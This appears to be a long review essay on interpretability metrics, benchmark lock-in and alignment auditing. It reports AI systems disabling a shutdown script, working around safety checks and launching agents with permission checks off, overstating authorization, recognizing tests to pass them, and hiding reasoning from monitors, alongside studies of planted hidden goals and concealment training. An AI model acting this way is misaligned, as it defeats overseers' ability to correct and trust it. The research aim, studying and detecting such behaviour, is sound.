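These three works are about AI models. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) discuss interpretability itself and divide it into two schools. One builds models whose structure is supposed to serve as the explanation, and the other explains ordinary models after training. They argue that both schools took the faithfulness of their explanations for granted. Researchers in the first school read attention weights as the importance of each word, although earlier layers had already mixed information from different words. The second school produced a long series of attribution methods that later studies discredited.

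Madsen and colleagues describe researchers who often trusted an explanation before measuring it properly. This problem differs from lock-in, in which a field relies too heavily on an established measure.

### Comparability and cheap scoring

Like the colleges that used the SAT, interpretability researchers value comparison with earlier results. *IBCircuit* (2026), which introduces a method for finding circuits, tests it on IOI and Greater-Than "for fair comparison with previous work". *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses the same two tasks and the same model, GPT-2 Small, though it adds a harder version of IOI with longer prompts.

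The scores are much less comparable than the names of the tasks suggest. Studies disagree on whether GPT-2 Small can do IOI. Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) the figure is 57 per cent, close to chance, and the right name is the most likely of all possible words only 13 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports near-perfect performance and then removes the sentences that the model gets wrong. Different definitions of a right answer explain some of this variation, but not the gap between 99.3 and 57 per cent. Both figures compare the same two names, so the sentences or some other part of the set-up must have differed.

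The College Board equated SAT scores so that they stayed comparable over time, but nobody does this for IOI scores. A researcher who moves from IOI to another task gives up a published circuit, ready-made sentences and a name that reviewers recognize, but not a continuous record of scores. The feedback that favors IOI is therefore weaker than the feedback that kept the SAT in use.

Automatic scoring that takes few resources is easier to find. Deletion tests and circuit scores need only a model and some computing time, and tests with people have stayed rare. But this convenience is not itself a feedback effect, because it doesn't depend on how many people already use the test. Machine scoring restricted the SAT because its makers dropped mathematics problems that the machines could not mark.

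Something similar has happened in circuit research, though to a lesser extent. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies examine how a model predicts a single next word, whereas people use these models to write whole passages. A one-word answer is easy to score, which is one reason researchers give for choosing IOI. The restriction is loosening. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 method that can find circuits for inputs of varying length.

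### Tools, users and self-fulfilling measures

The best evidence that tools favour one format comes from *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit for circuit research. Eleven of its thirteen methods for finding circuits need each prompt to be paired with an altered version. These pairs are freely available for IOI, but somebody has to write them for most other data. The toolkit's developers say this has kept the search for circuits "largely confined to the canonical task set". They have an interest in saying so, because their software creates the pairs automatically. But their library supports the claim, since they had tested seven of the thirteen methods only on GPT-2 and IOI.

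The format can't be the whole explanation, because *IBCircuit* uses IOI even though its method doesn't need altered prompts. IOI is a popular task for these tools, but they have no common metric, whereas typing schools all taught the same keyboard. Each research group tends to publish separate software with its own file format and choice of ablation, so *CircuitKIT* warns that numbers from different papers are not comparable.

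There is little sign so far that users demand a single number. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey in which 46.5 per cent of respondents had chosen an explanation method because it was popular, while 37.2 per cent cited rigorous research and testing. But 41.9 per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The percentages fit a sample of only 43 people, so they are a rough guide at best. They suggest that popularity helps a *method* spread, which is a kind of feedback, but people who can't check an explanation are not insisting on a particular score.

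Regulators could change this. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, list where the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks. The list includes the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, but not the faithfulness of explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers what would happen if a company had to file a circuit explanation as evidence. It varies seven reasonable choices in the analysis, finds that the evidence does not hold up when they change, and argues that certification would need a standard specification. Such a standard would make filings comparable, but it would also give one set of choices official users like those the SAT had, before researchers have agreed which choices are right.

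The last feedback is the one in Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's school example, where a measure changes what it measures. The clear examples in interpretability come from research models. The 2023 paper on insertion and deletion describes classifiers trained to do well on those metrics. Madsen and colleagues describe language models trained on texts with words missing, so that the inputs in a deletion test resemble their training data. This training can improve the test, because a drop in the score is then easier to interpret. But the researcher is now explaining a model adapted to suit the test, and Hsia and colleagues showed how a model can score well simply by treating incomplete texts differently.

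Sparse autoencoders are a more ordinary case, since researchers judged them partly by the same quantities they had trained them to optimize. Published answers can also influence later tests. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, for example, the language models drew on the literature to describe the IOI circuit.

### The case against lock-in

The simplest objection is that interpretability has no dominant benchmark to be locked into. Dehghani and colleagues identified one benchmark that every highly cited paper in their sample used. In interpretability, hundreds of papers have proposed their own metric or a new version of one, and seven early circuit studies each used a different combination of ablation choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, concludes that no single metric dominates and advises researchers to report several. Metrics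 can rank the same method very differently. In one set of rankings by Klein and colleagues, occlusion comes second out of 17 methods on one faithfulness metric and sixteenth on pixel flipping.

Zach Furman argues that this lack of a shared benchmark is the real problem. In most machine learning research, a public benchmark quickly eliminates bad ideas, so researchers can make progress even with weak statistics. Interpretability researchers have picked up the same habits, but they have no benchmark that measures whether they understand a network. He thinks this is why heatmaps, studies of single neurons and sparse autoencoders each attracted great excitement and then stalled when follow-up work found serious faults. As a warning, he cites a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to an old microprocessor whose workings were completely known. The methods produced plausible accounts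 that missed how the chip worked.

Someone replied that researchers could use models with planted mechanisms as their benchmark. Furman agreed that this was a good direction but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a model realistically can't be sure it learned the mechanism they intended, but if they force it to learn that mechanism, the model may not resemble the ones they care about.

Orgad and colleagues similarly write that interpretability "lacks clear signals of success", and that a paper can get published for the novelty of its method without demonstrating any use. This is almost the reverse of what Koch and Peterson found in the rest of AI, where record scores had replaced theoretical novelty as the main requirement. Dehghani and colleagues warn that in fields without agreed benchmarks, such as recommendation systems, researchers can choose the tests that suit their method, a practice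 they call "rigging the lottery". Some of what looks like healthy variety in interpretability may be the result of researchers choosing tests this way.

Methods have also come and gone quickly. Guided backpropagation and attention weights lost much of their credibility within a few years, and Google DeepMind lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders in 2025. This turnover is good evidence that the field isn't locked into a few methods. It is much weaker evidence about lock-in of metrics, which is the concern here, because a test can outlast many methods, just as QWERTY outlasted most typewriter companies.

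Finally, shared measures have exposed weak methods. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach to speech recognition as "dumb engineering", and years of debate had not settled the matter. At the first DARPA speech contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules, and it won decisively the next year. In interpretability, the AxBench and MIB benchmarks similarly exposed weaknesses in SAE features.

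*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues for shared measures in general. Statisticians advised locking test data away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet, and the benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". *Benchmarking Is Broken* even uses the SAT as a model, because its makers put so much effort into fairness and credibility, and asks why AI should settle for less.

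These arguments rule out the strongest version of the comparison, because no organization in interpretability has the power that DARPA had over grants or colleges had over applicants, and no single score decides what gets published. But a particular task or metric could still have become hard to abandon.

### Verdicts on deletion, IOI and SAE scores

The table applies the three tests of lock-in to each case.

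| | Could the early choice have gone otherwise? | Did leaving become more expensive? | Did it persist after a better option was known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion metrics | Only in the details | Slightly | It persisted, but the alternatives had serious faults too |
| The IOI task | Yes | Yes, to a moderate degree | Partly |
| Early SAE scores | Hardly | Slightly | They persisted alongside newer scores |

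On this evidence, deletion metrics are not locked in. Several groups seem to have developed the basic test independently, though details such as the colour used to fill deleted areas could easily have been different. Software libraries make the standard versions convenient, but researchers can report other metrics in the same paper.

Retraining a network for every comparison takes a lot of compute, which probably discouraged people from using ROAR. But it would take just as much if nobody had ever used a deletion metric. David's typists, by contrast, found it hard to switch keyboards only because they had already learned QWERTY. Earlier benchmark choices need not explain why researchers choose a test that takes little compute over one that takes more and has its own faults.

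A stricter version of the third test may soon be possible. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) creates explanations of known quality by degrading good ones, then checks whether a metric ranks them correctly. Only two of five established metrics did so reliably. Two others ranked degraded explanations above faithful ones, and the fifth scored a randomly reordered curve above the original. It is too early to know how researchers will respond. If they are still using metrics that fail this kind of check in several years, the case for lock-in will be stronger.

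IOI is the best candidate for lock-in. Wang and colleagues had good reasons for choosing it, but many other simple language tasks would have met their requirements. Switching to another task became harder as IOI gained a published circuit, ready-made pairs of prompts and a series of papers to compare with. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that the published circuit was an imperfect standard for judging other results, and since 2025 MIB has offered other tasks in the same format. Yet all three circuit teams in the 2025 competition submitted results on IOI, and none did so on the harder science questions.

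The task has also persisted in work that moves away from the original experiment. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* concludes that GPT-2 Small does not solve IOI, and responds by switching to three models with about a billion active parameters rather than changing the task.

Two things weaken the case for lock-in. The competition's organizers thought that limits on memory and computing time might explain the missing results. If so, this is partly another case of researchers favoring tests that need less computation. A familiar task is also scientifically useful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes research on Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Researchers already knew GPT-2 Small's circuit for IOI, so they could see that Mamba solves the task differently, partly by shifting each name one position forward.

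IOI is therefore partly locked in as a task, though it seems researchers could still move away from it. Software that writes the paired prompts automatically could help show why they keep using it. If researchers who have the software move on to other tasks, the main obstacle was the work of preparing the data. If they stay with IOI, comparability or habit probably matters more.

**Early SAE scores** fail the first test, because almost any group would have reported the quantities it had trained its autoencoders on. They arguably fail the second too, since SAEBench can calculate both the old and new scores for the same autoencoder. The old scores did last, but Chanin's audit showed that they were precise, which is a good reason to keep them. Within about two years of the first enthusiasm for SAEs, researchers had published a broader benchmark, audited it and compared SAEs with simpler methods.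 The field may have put too much effort into improving the early scores, but it could correct that mistake fairly easily.

### The idea behind the metrics

All three cases share an idea older than any of the benchmarks, that an explanation is good if removing or keeping the parts it identifies changes the model's output as predicted. Researchers applied this idea to pixels in 2015, to words in 2019 and to attention heads in 2022. Loss recovered, one of the early SAE scores, tests whether the model still works when only the reconstruction is kept.

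The idea has survived even in proposals to start afresh. Madsen and colleagues describe three possible new directions for interpretability. The first is to train a model so that researchers can measure faithfulness by deleting inputs. The second is to train a model to work from only the inputs that an explanation keeps. The third is to have models explain themselves in words, but they found little evidence that these explanations were faithful and no known way to make them so.

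The idea is far more entrenched than any benchmark that uses it, but that does not make it a case of lock-in. Different groups seem to have arrived at it independently, and biologists have long used the same reasoning when they disable a gene to find out what it does. The idea also leaves a lot of room for disagreement, since researchers have changed the replacement signals, retrained the models and split one score into two without giving it up. It has most likely survived because rivals such as parameter randomization and planted mechanisms are less widely applicable.

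An idea can crowd out others without being locked in. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that researchers should start from a claim about how a system works, then design an experiment to look for the behaviour the claim predicts. Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 when they predicted which extra sentence would mislead GPT-2 Small. Later researchers re-examined their faithfulness score in great detail and built a public benchmark from similar scores, but the prediction test did not become a standard part of circuit evaluation.

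## Do today's metrics measure what alignment needs?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as people intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Researchers hope interpretability can help by revealing problems that a model's outputs don't show. Most current metrics measure only how well an explanation accounts for a model's outputs on prompts that a researcher has chosen. Newer tests, in which auditors search a model for a hidden behaviour, come much closer to measuring what alignment needs. But researchers planted most of those behaviours themselves, and behaviours that arise naturally may be harder to find.

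### What alignment researchers want from an explanation

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, progress in the field promises "greater assurance over AI system behavior". That could mean at least four things:

1. Finding what a model conceals. A developer wants to know whether a model has a goal, or a piece of knowledge, that it does not reveal when asked.
2. Predicting behaviour in new situations. Users will put the model into circumstances that the developer never tried.
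3. Monitoring a model in use. A program reads the model's internal activity or written reasoning while it works, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong.
4. Supporting a claim of absence. Before handing a model control of something important, the developer wants evidence that it has no mechanism for, say, sabotage.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds repair, in which researchers trace a problem to its cause and edit the model precisely, though this requires finding the problem first.

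Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support. A team that finds a hidden goal can demonstrate it to others, but a team that finds none has to show that its search would have found one if it existed.

### From a score to a conclusion

Cronbach and Meehl wanted psychologists to justify the conclusions they drew from test scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the modern version of that theory to machine learning benchmarks. They summarize it in a formula:

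M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for some assumptions, and I for the inference. The scores support the inference only when combined with the assumptions.

The most basic inference from a test score is that the model will do about as well on new examples of the same kind. This is sound if the test examples played no part in building the model, are independent random draws from one population, and are numerous enough. Broader inferences need more support. To conclude from scores on the ImageNet photographs that computers are getting better at recognizing images in general, one must also assume that ImageNet represents the general task. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions that would make it valid, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

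They write about benchmarks for predictions, but the procedure works equally well for explanations.

| Score | What it supports directly | What an alignment claim also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion metric | Removing these inputs changes this output by this much | The output changed because of the missing information, not because the input looked strange |
| Circuit faithfulness | With this ablation, the circuit performs like the model on this task | The rest of the model stays unimportant on other prompts |
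| Loss recovered by an SAE | The reconstruction preserves most next-word predictions on ordinary text | The lost part contains nothing dangerous |
| Automated feature rating | A description predicts which sampled texts activate a feature | The description also holds for unusual texts, and the model uses the feature as described |

A higher score does not support the assumptions in the last column. An SAE that recovers 99 per cent of the loss instead of 94 may still leave out the feature an auditor needs.

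Researchers can test some of these assumptions, such as the assumption that a circuit does not depend on arbitrary choices in the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* proposes a simple check for anyone who submits a circuit as evidence to a regulator. The submitter lists every defensible version of the analysis, runs them all, and reports the share that lead to the most common claim. If the regulator tolerates 5 per cent disagreement, at least 190 of 200 analyses must agree. The regulator does not have to decide which analysis is right, but the check could miss a mistake that all 190 share.

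Overstated conclusions seem to be common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had language models compare the strength of published claims with the strength of the methods behind them. A typical overclaim is that a feature causes a behaviour, when the evidence shows only that the two occur together. Four models flagged between 34 and 51 per cent of the claims they rated. These figures are rough because the models agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52 to 0.64 depending on the type of paper.

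### A behaviour on one prompt in 10,000

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 and behaves well otherwise. An explanation that describes the good behaviour perfectly but leaves out the harmful mechanism would still match the model on 99.99 per cent of prompts.

Explanation B includes the harmful mechanism and gets all 100 of those prompts right, but it is wrong about 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, so it matches the model only 99.00 per cent of the time overall. A benchmark based on matching would rank A first, even though a developer would learn about the harmful mechanism only from B.

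Scoring the harmful prompts separately would reverse the ranking, since A would get 0 per cent and B 100. But an auditor who had the harmful prompts needed to do this would already know about the behaviour.

More testing helps, though slowly. The chance that n random prompts include no harmful case is 0.9999ⁿ.

| Prompts tested | Chance of seeing no harmful case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
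| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

These figures apply only if the test prompts are drawn at random from the prompts the model will receive in use, and circuit studies do not sample this way. Wang and colleagues built all their IOI sentences from 15 templates, so testing a million more of them would teach us nothing about how GPT-2 Small responds to a request for medical advice. Sampling also helps little if the harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that testers never include.

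A related problem in monitoring is that overall accuracy can mislead when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million answers are harmful, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Its overall accuracy is 99 per cent, lower than the 99.99 per cent of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

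Rates this low occur in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic's monitoring caught such behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it covered. The figure excludes anything the monitoring missed. The company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic also tests whether its models can deliberately take an action only very rarely, an ability it says could help a model evade safeguards.

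### Searching for a planted goal

An auditing game gives researchers a rare chance to check a search against a known answer. One team trains a hidden goal into a model, and other teams try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the hidden goal was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it. Success in such a game is direct evidence, which no faithfulness score provides, that people can sometimes find goals hidden in a model.

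Four teams are too few to compare methods, and nobody can play again once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, which won 42 per cent of the time. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark of 56 models. They started with Llama 3.3 70B and 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it.

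Anthropic reports that the models trained on conversations confessed to their planted behaviours in response to about 9 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on documents in response to about 51 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted models that would conceal the behaviours, so they trained each one not to confess, again in two ways. One method trained the model on rewritten answers that revealed nothing. The other also penalized the original confessions, and produced more secretive models. With two ways of planting each of the 14 behaviours and two ways of concealing it, there are 56 models.

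The auditor is an AI agent that chats with a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, in bulk | 51.6% |
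| Reading conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools that use a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models that were easiest to audit, those trained on documents with the weaker concealment. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment. SAEs gave little benefit on average but helped noticeably with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 without SAEs and eight with them, after features related to AI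 governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 15 with each of two bulk prompting tools.

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheats at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests in that model, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of this gap, even testing whether a tool's output contains the answer can be a poor way to judge whether the tool helps an investigation.

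An AuditBench score is much closer to what alignment needs than loss recovered is, but it has limits. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because someone auditing a real model would not be told which guess was right. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. That error rate matters a great deal for any claim that a behaviour is absent.

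### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural fault might be spread more widely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, points out that teams in the 2025 game also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A developer looking for a goal that arose by accident may have no such documents to find.

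A tool's success also depends on how the hidden behaviour was planted. In AuditBench, the easiest and hardest groups of models had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training, but the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly to conceal its behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a hidden goal that arose naturally, and Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of model.

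Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested both planted and natural behaviours. Their idea is that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has it in some other context. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small, random share of its parameters to change. They compare the result with training that changes all of them:

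R = score with limited training ÷ score with full training

If a judge scores the behaviour at 3.2 after limited training and 5.0 after full training, R is 0.64.

Researchers planted five behaviours that appear only when a model's instructions suggest that nobody will review its answers. One model, for example, then stops warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard attacks, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from harmless controls. Limited training could distinguish them, usually when 3 to 10 per cent of the parameters were free to change.

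They also tested two natural behaviours. The first was Gemma3-27b-it's tendency to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. With 15 to 25 per cent of the trainable parameters free, it expressed about as much distress as after full training, while two models without this tendency did not. The second was that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found this behaviour, but had not found the model lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the trainable parameters free, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

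This is encouraging because the auditor does not need to know the trigger, so avoids much of the sampling problem. But the auditor still has to guess the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

AuditBench is already becoming a common reference point. Kane and colleagues used seven of its smaller models, leaving out those that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the existing AuditBench agent to look for hidden preferences, such as a liking for owls or Fanta, but counted a run as a success only if the final report named the exact preference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two new methods on AuditBench's 56 models and compared them with the previous "state-of-the-art". One of the new methods did much better than the previous best on models trained on documents,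 but hardly any better on models trained on conversations.

Researchers could easily have chosen other behaviours, and free models and software now make AuditBench convenient, so it could pass the first two tests of lock-in within a few years. It came out in February 2026, too recently to judge the third. The variety in its training methods offers some protection, because a benchmark with only document-trained models would have made that new method look like a general success.

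### Audits of released models

Audits of models that companies release avoid the problem of artificial behaviours, but auditors have no known correct answers to check their findings against. In the clearest example, Google DeepMind recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

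Here researchers used interpretability to correct a measurement that had stopped working. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a method can do this. However, the conclusion assumes that the subtracted direction didn't also contain something related to misbehaviour. If it did, subtracting it might have *caused* the bad actions. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened.

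Later audits looked for concealment. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic was therefore still using SAEs after Google DeepMind had lowered their priority. *Section 4a*, from the same summary, reports that features for breaking rules and hiding it were often active during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of this. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic concluded that the later Claude Mythos 5 was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them.

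To support that conclusion, an active feature must have a correct label that describes how the model represents its own action, not just the topic of the text. A model processing a crime novel, for example, might well activate a feature for concealment. These audits are evidence that internal activity can add to what testers see from outside, but without a known answer to check against, it is hard to tell how often such readings are wrong.

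### Does written reasoning reflect real reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is the most convenient thing to monitor because people can read it. But a monitor that depends on it will fail if the model reaches its answer some other way, so researchers have also developed faithfulness metrics for written reasoning.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied six of them. Four alter the text of the reasoning:

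- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Adding Mistake inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler Token replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part and lets the model write the rest again.

In the first three, a large fall in the probability of the original answer counts as a sign of faithful reasoning, because the answer evidently depended on the text. These tests apply the deletion test to sentences the model wrote itself. For Paraphrasing, the probability should stay the same, since the meaning has not changed.

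A fifth metric checks whether the words in the question that influence the answer also influence the reasoning. The sixth changes the model instead of the text. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step at a time, and the score is the fraction of steps for which this changes the answer.

Earlier studies had compared such metrics on fixed examples. Sun and colleagues asked what happens when a model is trained to do well on one metric. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with the chosen metric, and trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring one or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Then they measured the trained model with the other metrics. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

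The metrics partly agreed. Training on the unlearning metric improved the text-based ones in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on the text-based ones improved the unlearning metric in 40 of 48. Among the four metrics that alter the reasoning, training on one improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, or two-thirds, compared with about half expected by chance if the metrics were unrelated. Training on Adding Mistake worsened Paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases.

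These scores are for one model, Llama3.1-8B, on one set of questions. Higher is better in the first three columns, and zero is best in the last.

| Trained for | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
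| Filler Token | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| First and third combined | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

For the last row, Sun and colleagues merged the model trained for Early Answering with the one trained for Filler Token. The first three scores more than doubled, while Paraphrasing got worse. A developer who reported only the first three could announce a large gain in faithfulness. A simpler interpretation is that the model's answers became more sensitive to any change in the text, including changes that should not affect them.

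Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the six metrics is valid, because nobody has a record of the real reasoning to compare them with. We can conclude only that the metrics share something but are not interchangeable. The results also may not hold for the largest models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

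### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to such problems by changing its goal, which had been to reverse-engineer networks completely. In the December 2025 post, it proposed starting from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, choosing a "proxy task" that researchers can carry out with today's models, and trying the simplest methods first. For instance, a team could run an auditing game to make progress on finding hidden goals.

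The team wrote that it had learned little in its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly because it had judged them by reconstruction error and sparsity. Lower error was clearly better, but nobody could say what a given error meant for practical use. The team now thinks researchers should judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by results on tasks.

Its example of the simple approach concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished some mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need access to the model's internals, but they did need its written reasoning to be informative, and it may not be if a model is trying to hide its motives.

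The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can fail like any other metric. A lie detector that detects only thoughts like "I should lie now" would get perfect scores on some tests but miss a careful liar. The team therefore recommends regularly checking whether a task still represents the real goal and replacing it if it doesn't. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical blog post, argues that researchers have to choose between understanding the machine and "moving the metric". One commenter on DeepMind's post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

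Leo Gao defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He says testing a model from outside is like debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, while understanding the model's mechanism is like using a proper debugger. He argues that if we don't know why an approach works, it may stop working without warning when models change.

Gao thinks the field can measure progress towards full understanding. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. His team's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over the model's whole training data instead of over sentences for the same task. He notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because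 his team trained new models to be easy to interpret.

Gao says that the strictest metrics researchers can think of give every current method a score of exactly zero, so they use weaker ones. He adds that few people want to publish a result on a harder test if it looks no more impressive than earlier circuits. This is a small version of the feedback behind lock-in, since researchers who adopt the better measure get worse-looking numbers. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more.

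A commenter on his post explained why full understanding is so demanding. To be certain of one answer about a model, a person has to rule out hidden structure *anywhere* in it that would change the answer. The backup heads in the IOI circuit show how easy it is to miss such structure, even in a small model. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, reached a similar conclusion. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision for interpretability "probably dead".

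The two sides mostly disagree about what to aim for. DeepMind's proxy tasks are better suited to finding and monitoring specific problems. Gao's approach is aimed more directly at predicting new behaviour and ruling out dangerous mechanisms, but it has not yet done either for a model people use.

### Interpretability as a form of evaluation

In *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, Potts (2025) is more optimistic about the field than about its safety record so far. He responds to doubts that neural networks are too complex to understand by arguing that engineers built them and can inspect every part, whereas biologists persist with far less accessible systems. He also disputes the claim that the research has not improved any models, citing examples such as a 2013 attribution method that helped its inventors design a record-setting image classifier. But he counts informal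 study of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes successes easier to find.

Potts concedes the point about safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and changed its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit or feature played a part. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs to test its behaviour, and invest in interpretability for the time when those tests stop working. The Sonnet 4.5 audit was soon such a case, although the tool that helped was a steering direction made from one pair of prompts, not a detailed explanation.

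*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining a model should be part of evaluating it. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and testing only their outputs cannot reveal the difference. The paper requires that an experiment could prove the explanation wrong, that other researchers get the same result, and that the explanation predicts something new.

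One of their examples is a translation model that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "doctor", and in the training data every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model assumes gender from profession, or it might detect men. Both explanations fit the existing data. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish them, because only a neuron that detects men should respond.

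Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods against their conditions.

| Method | Could be proved wrong | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models built around concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are one group's judgements, not measurements, and they don't cover circuits or deletion-based heatmaps. DeepMind's team would probably accept the last condition, since the team says a proxy task can be as simple as a prediction that might turn out to be false.

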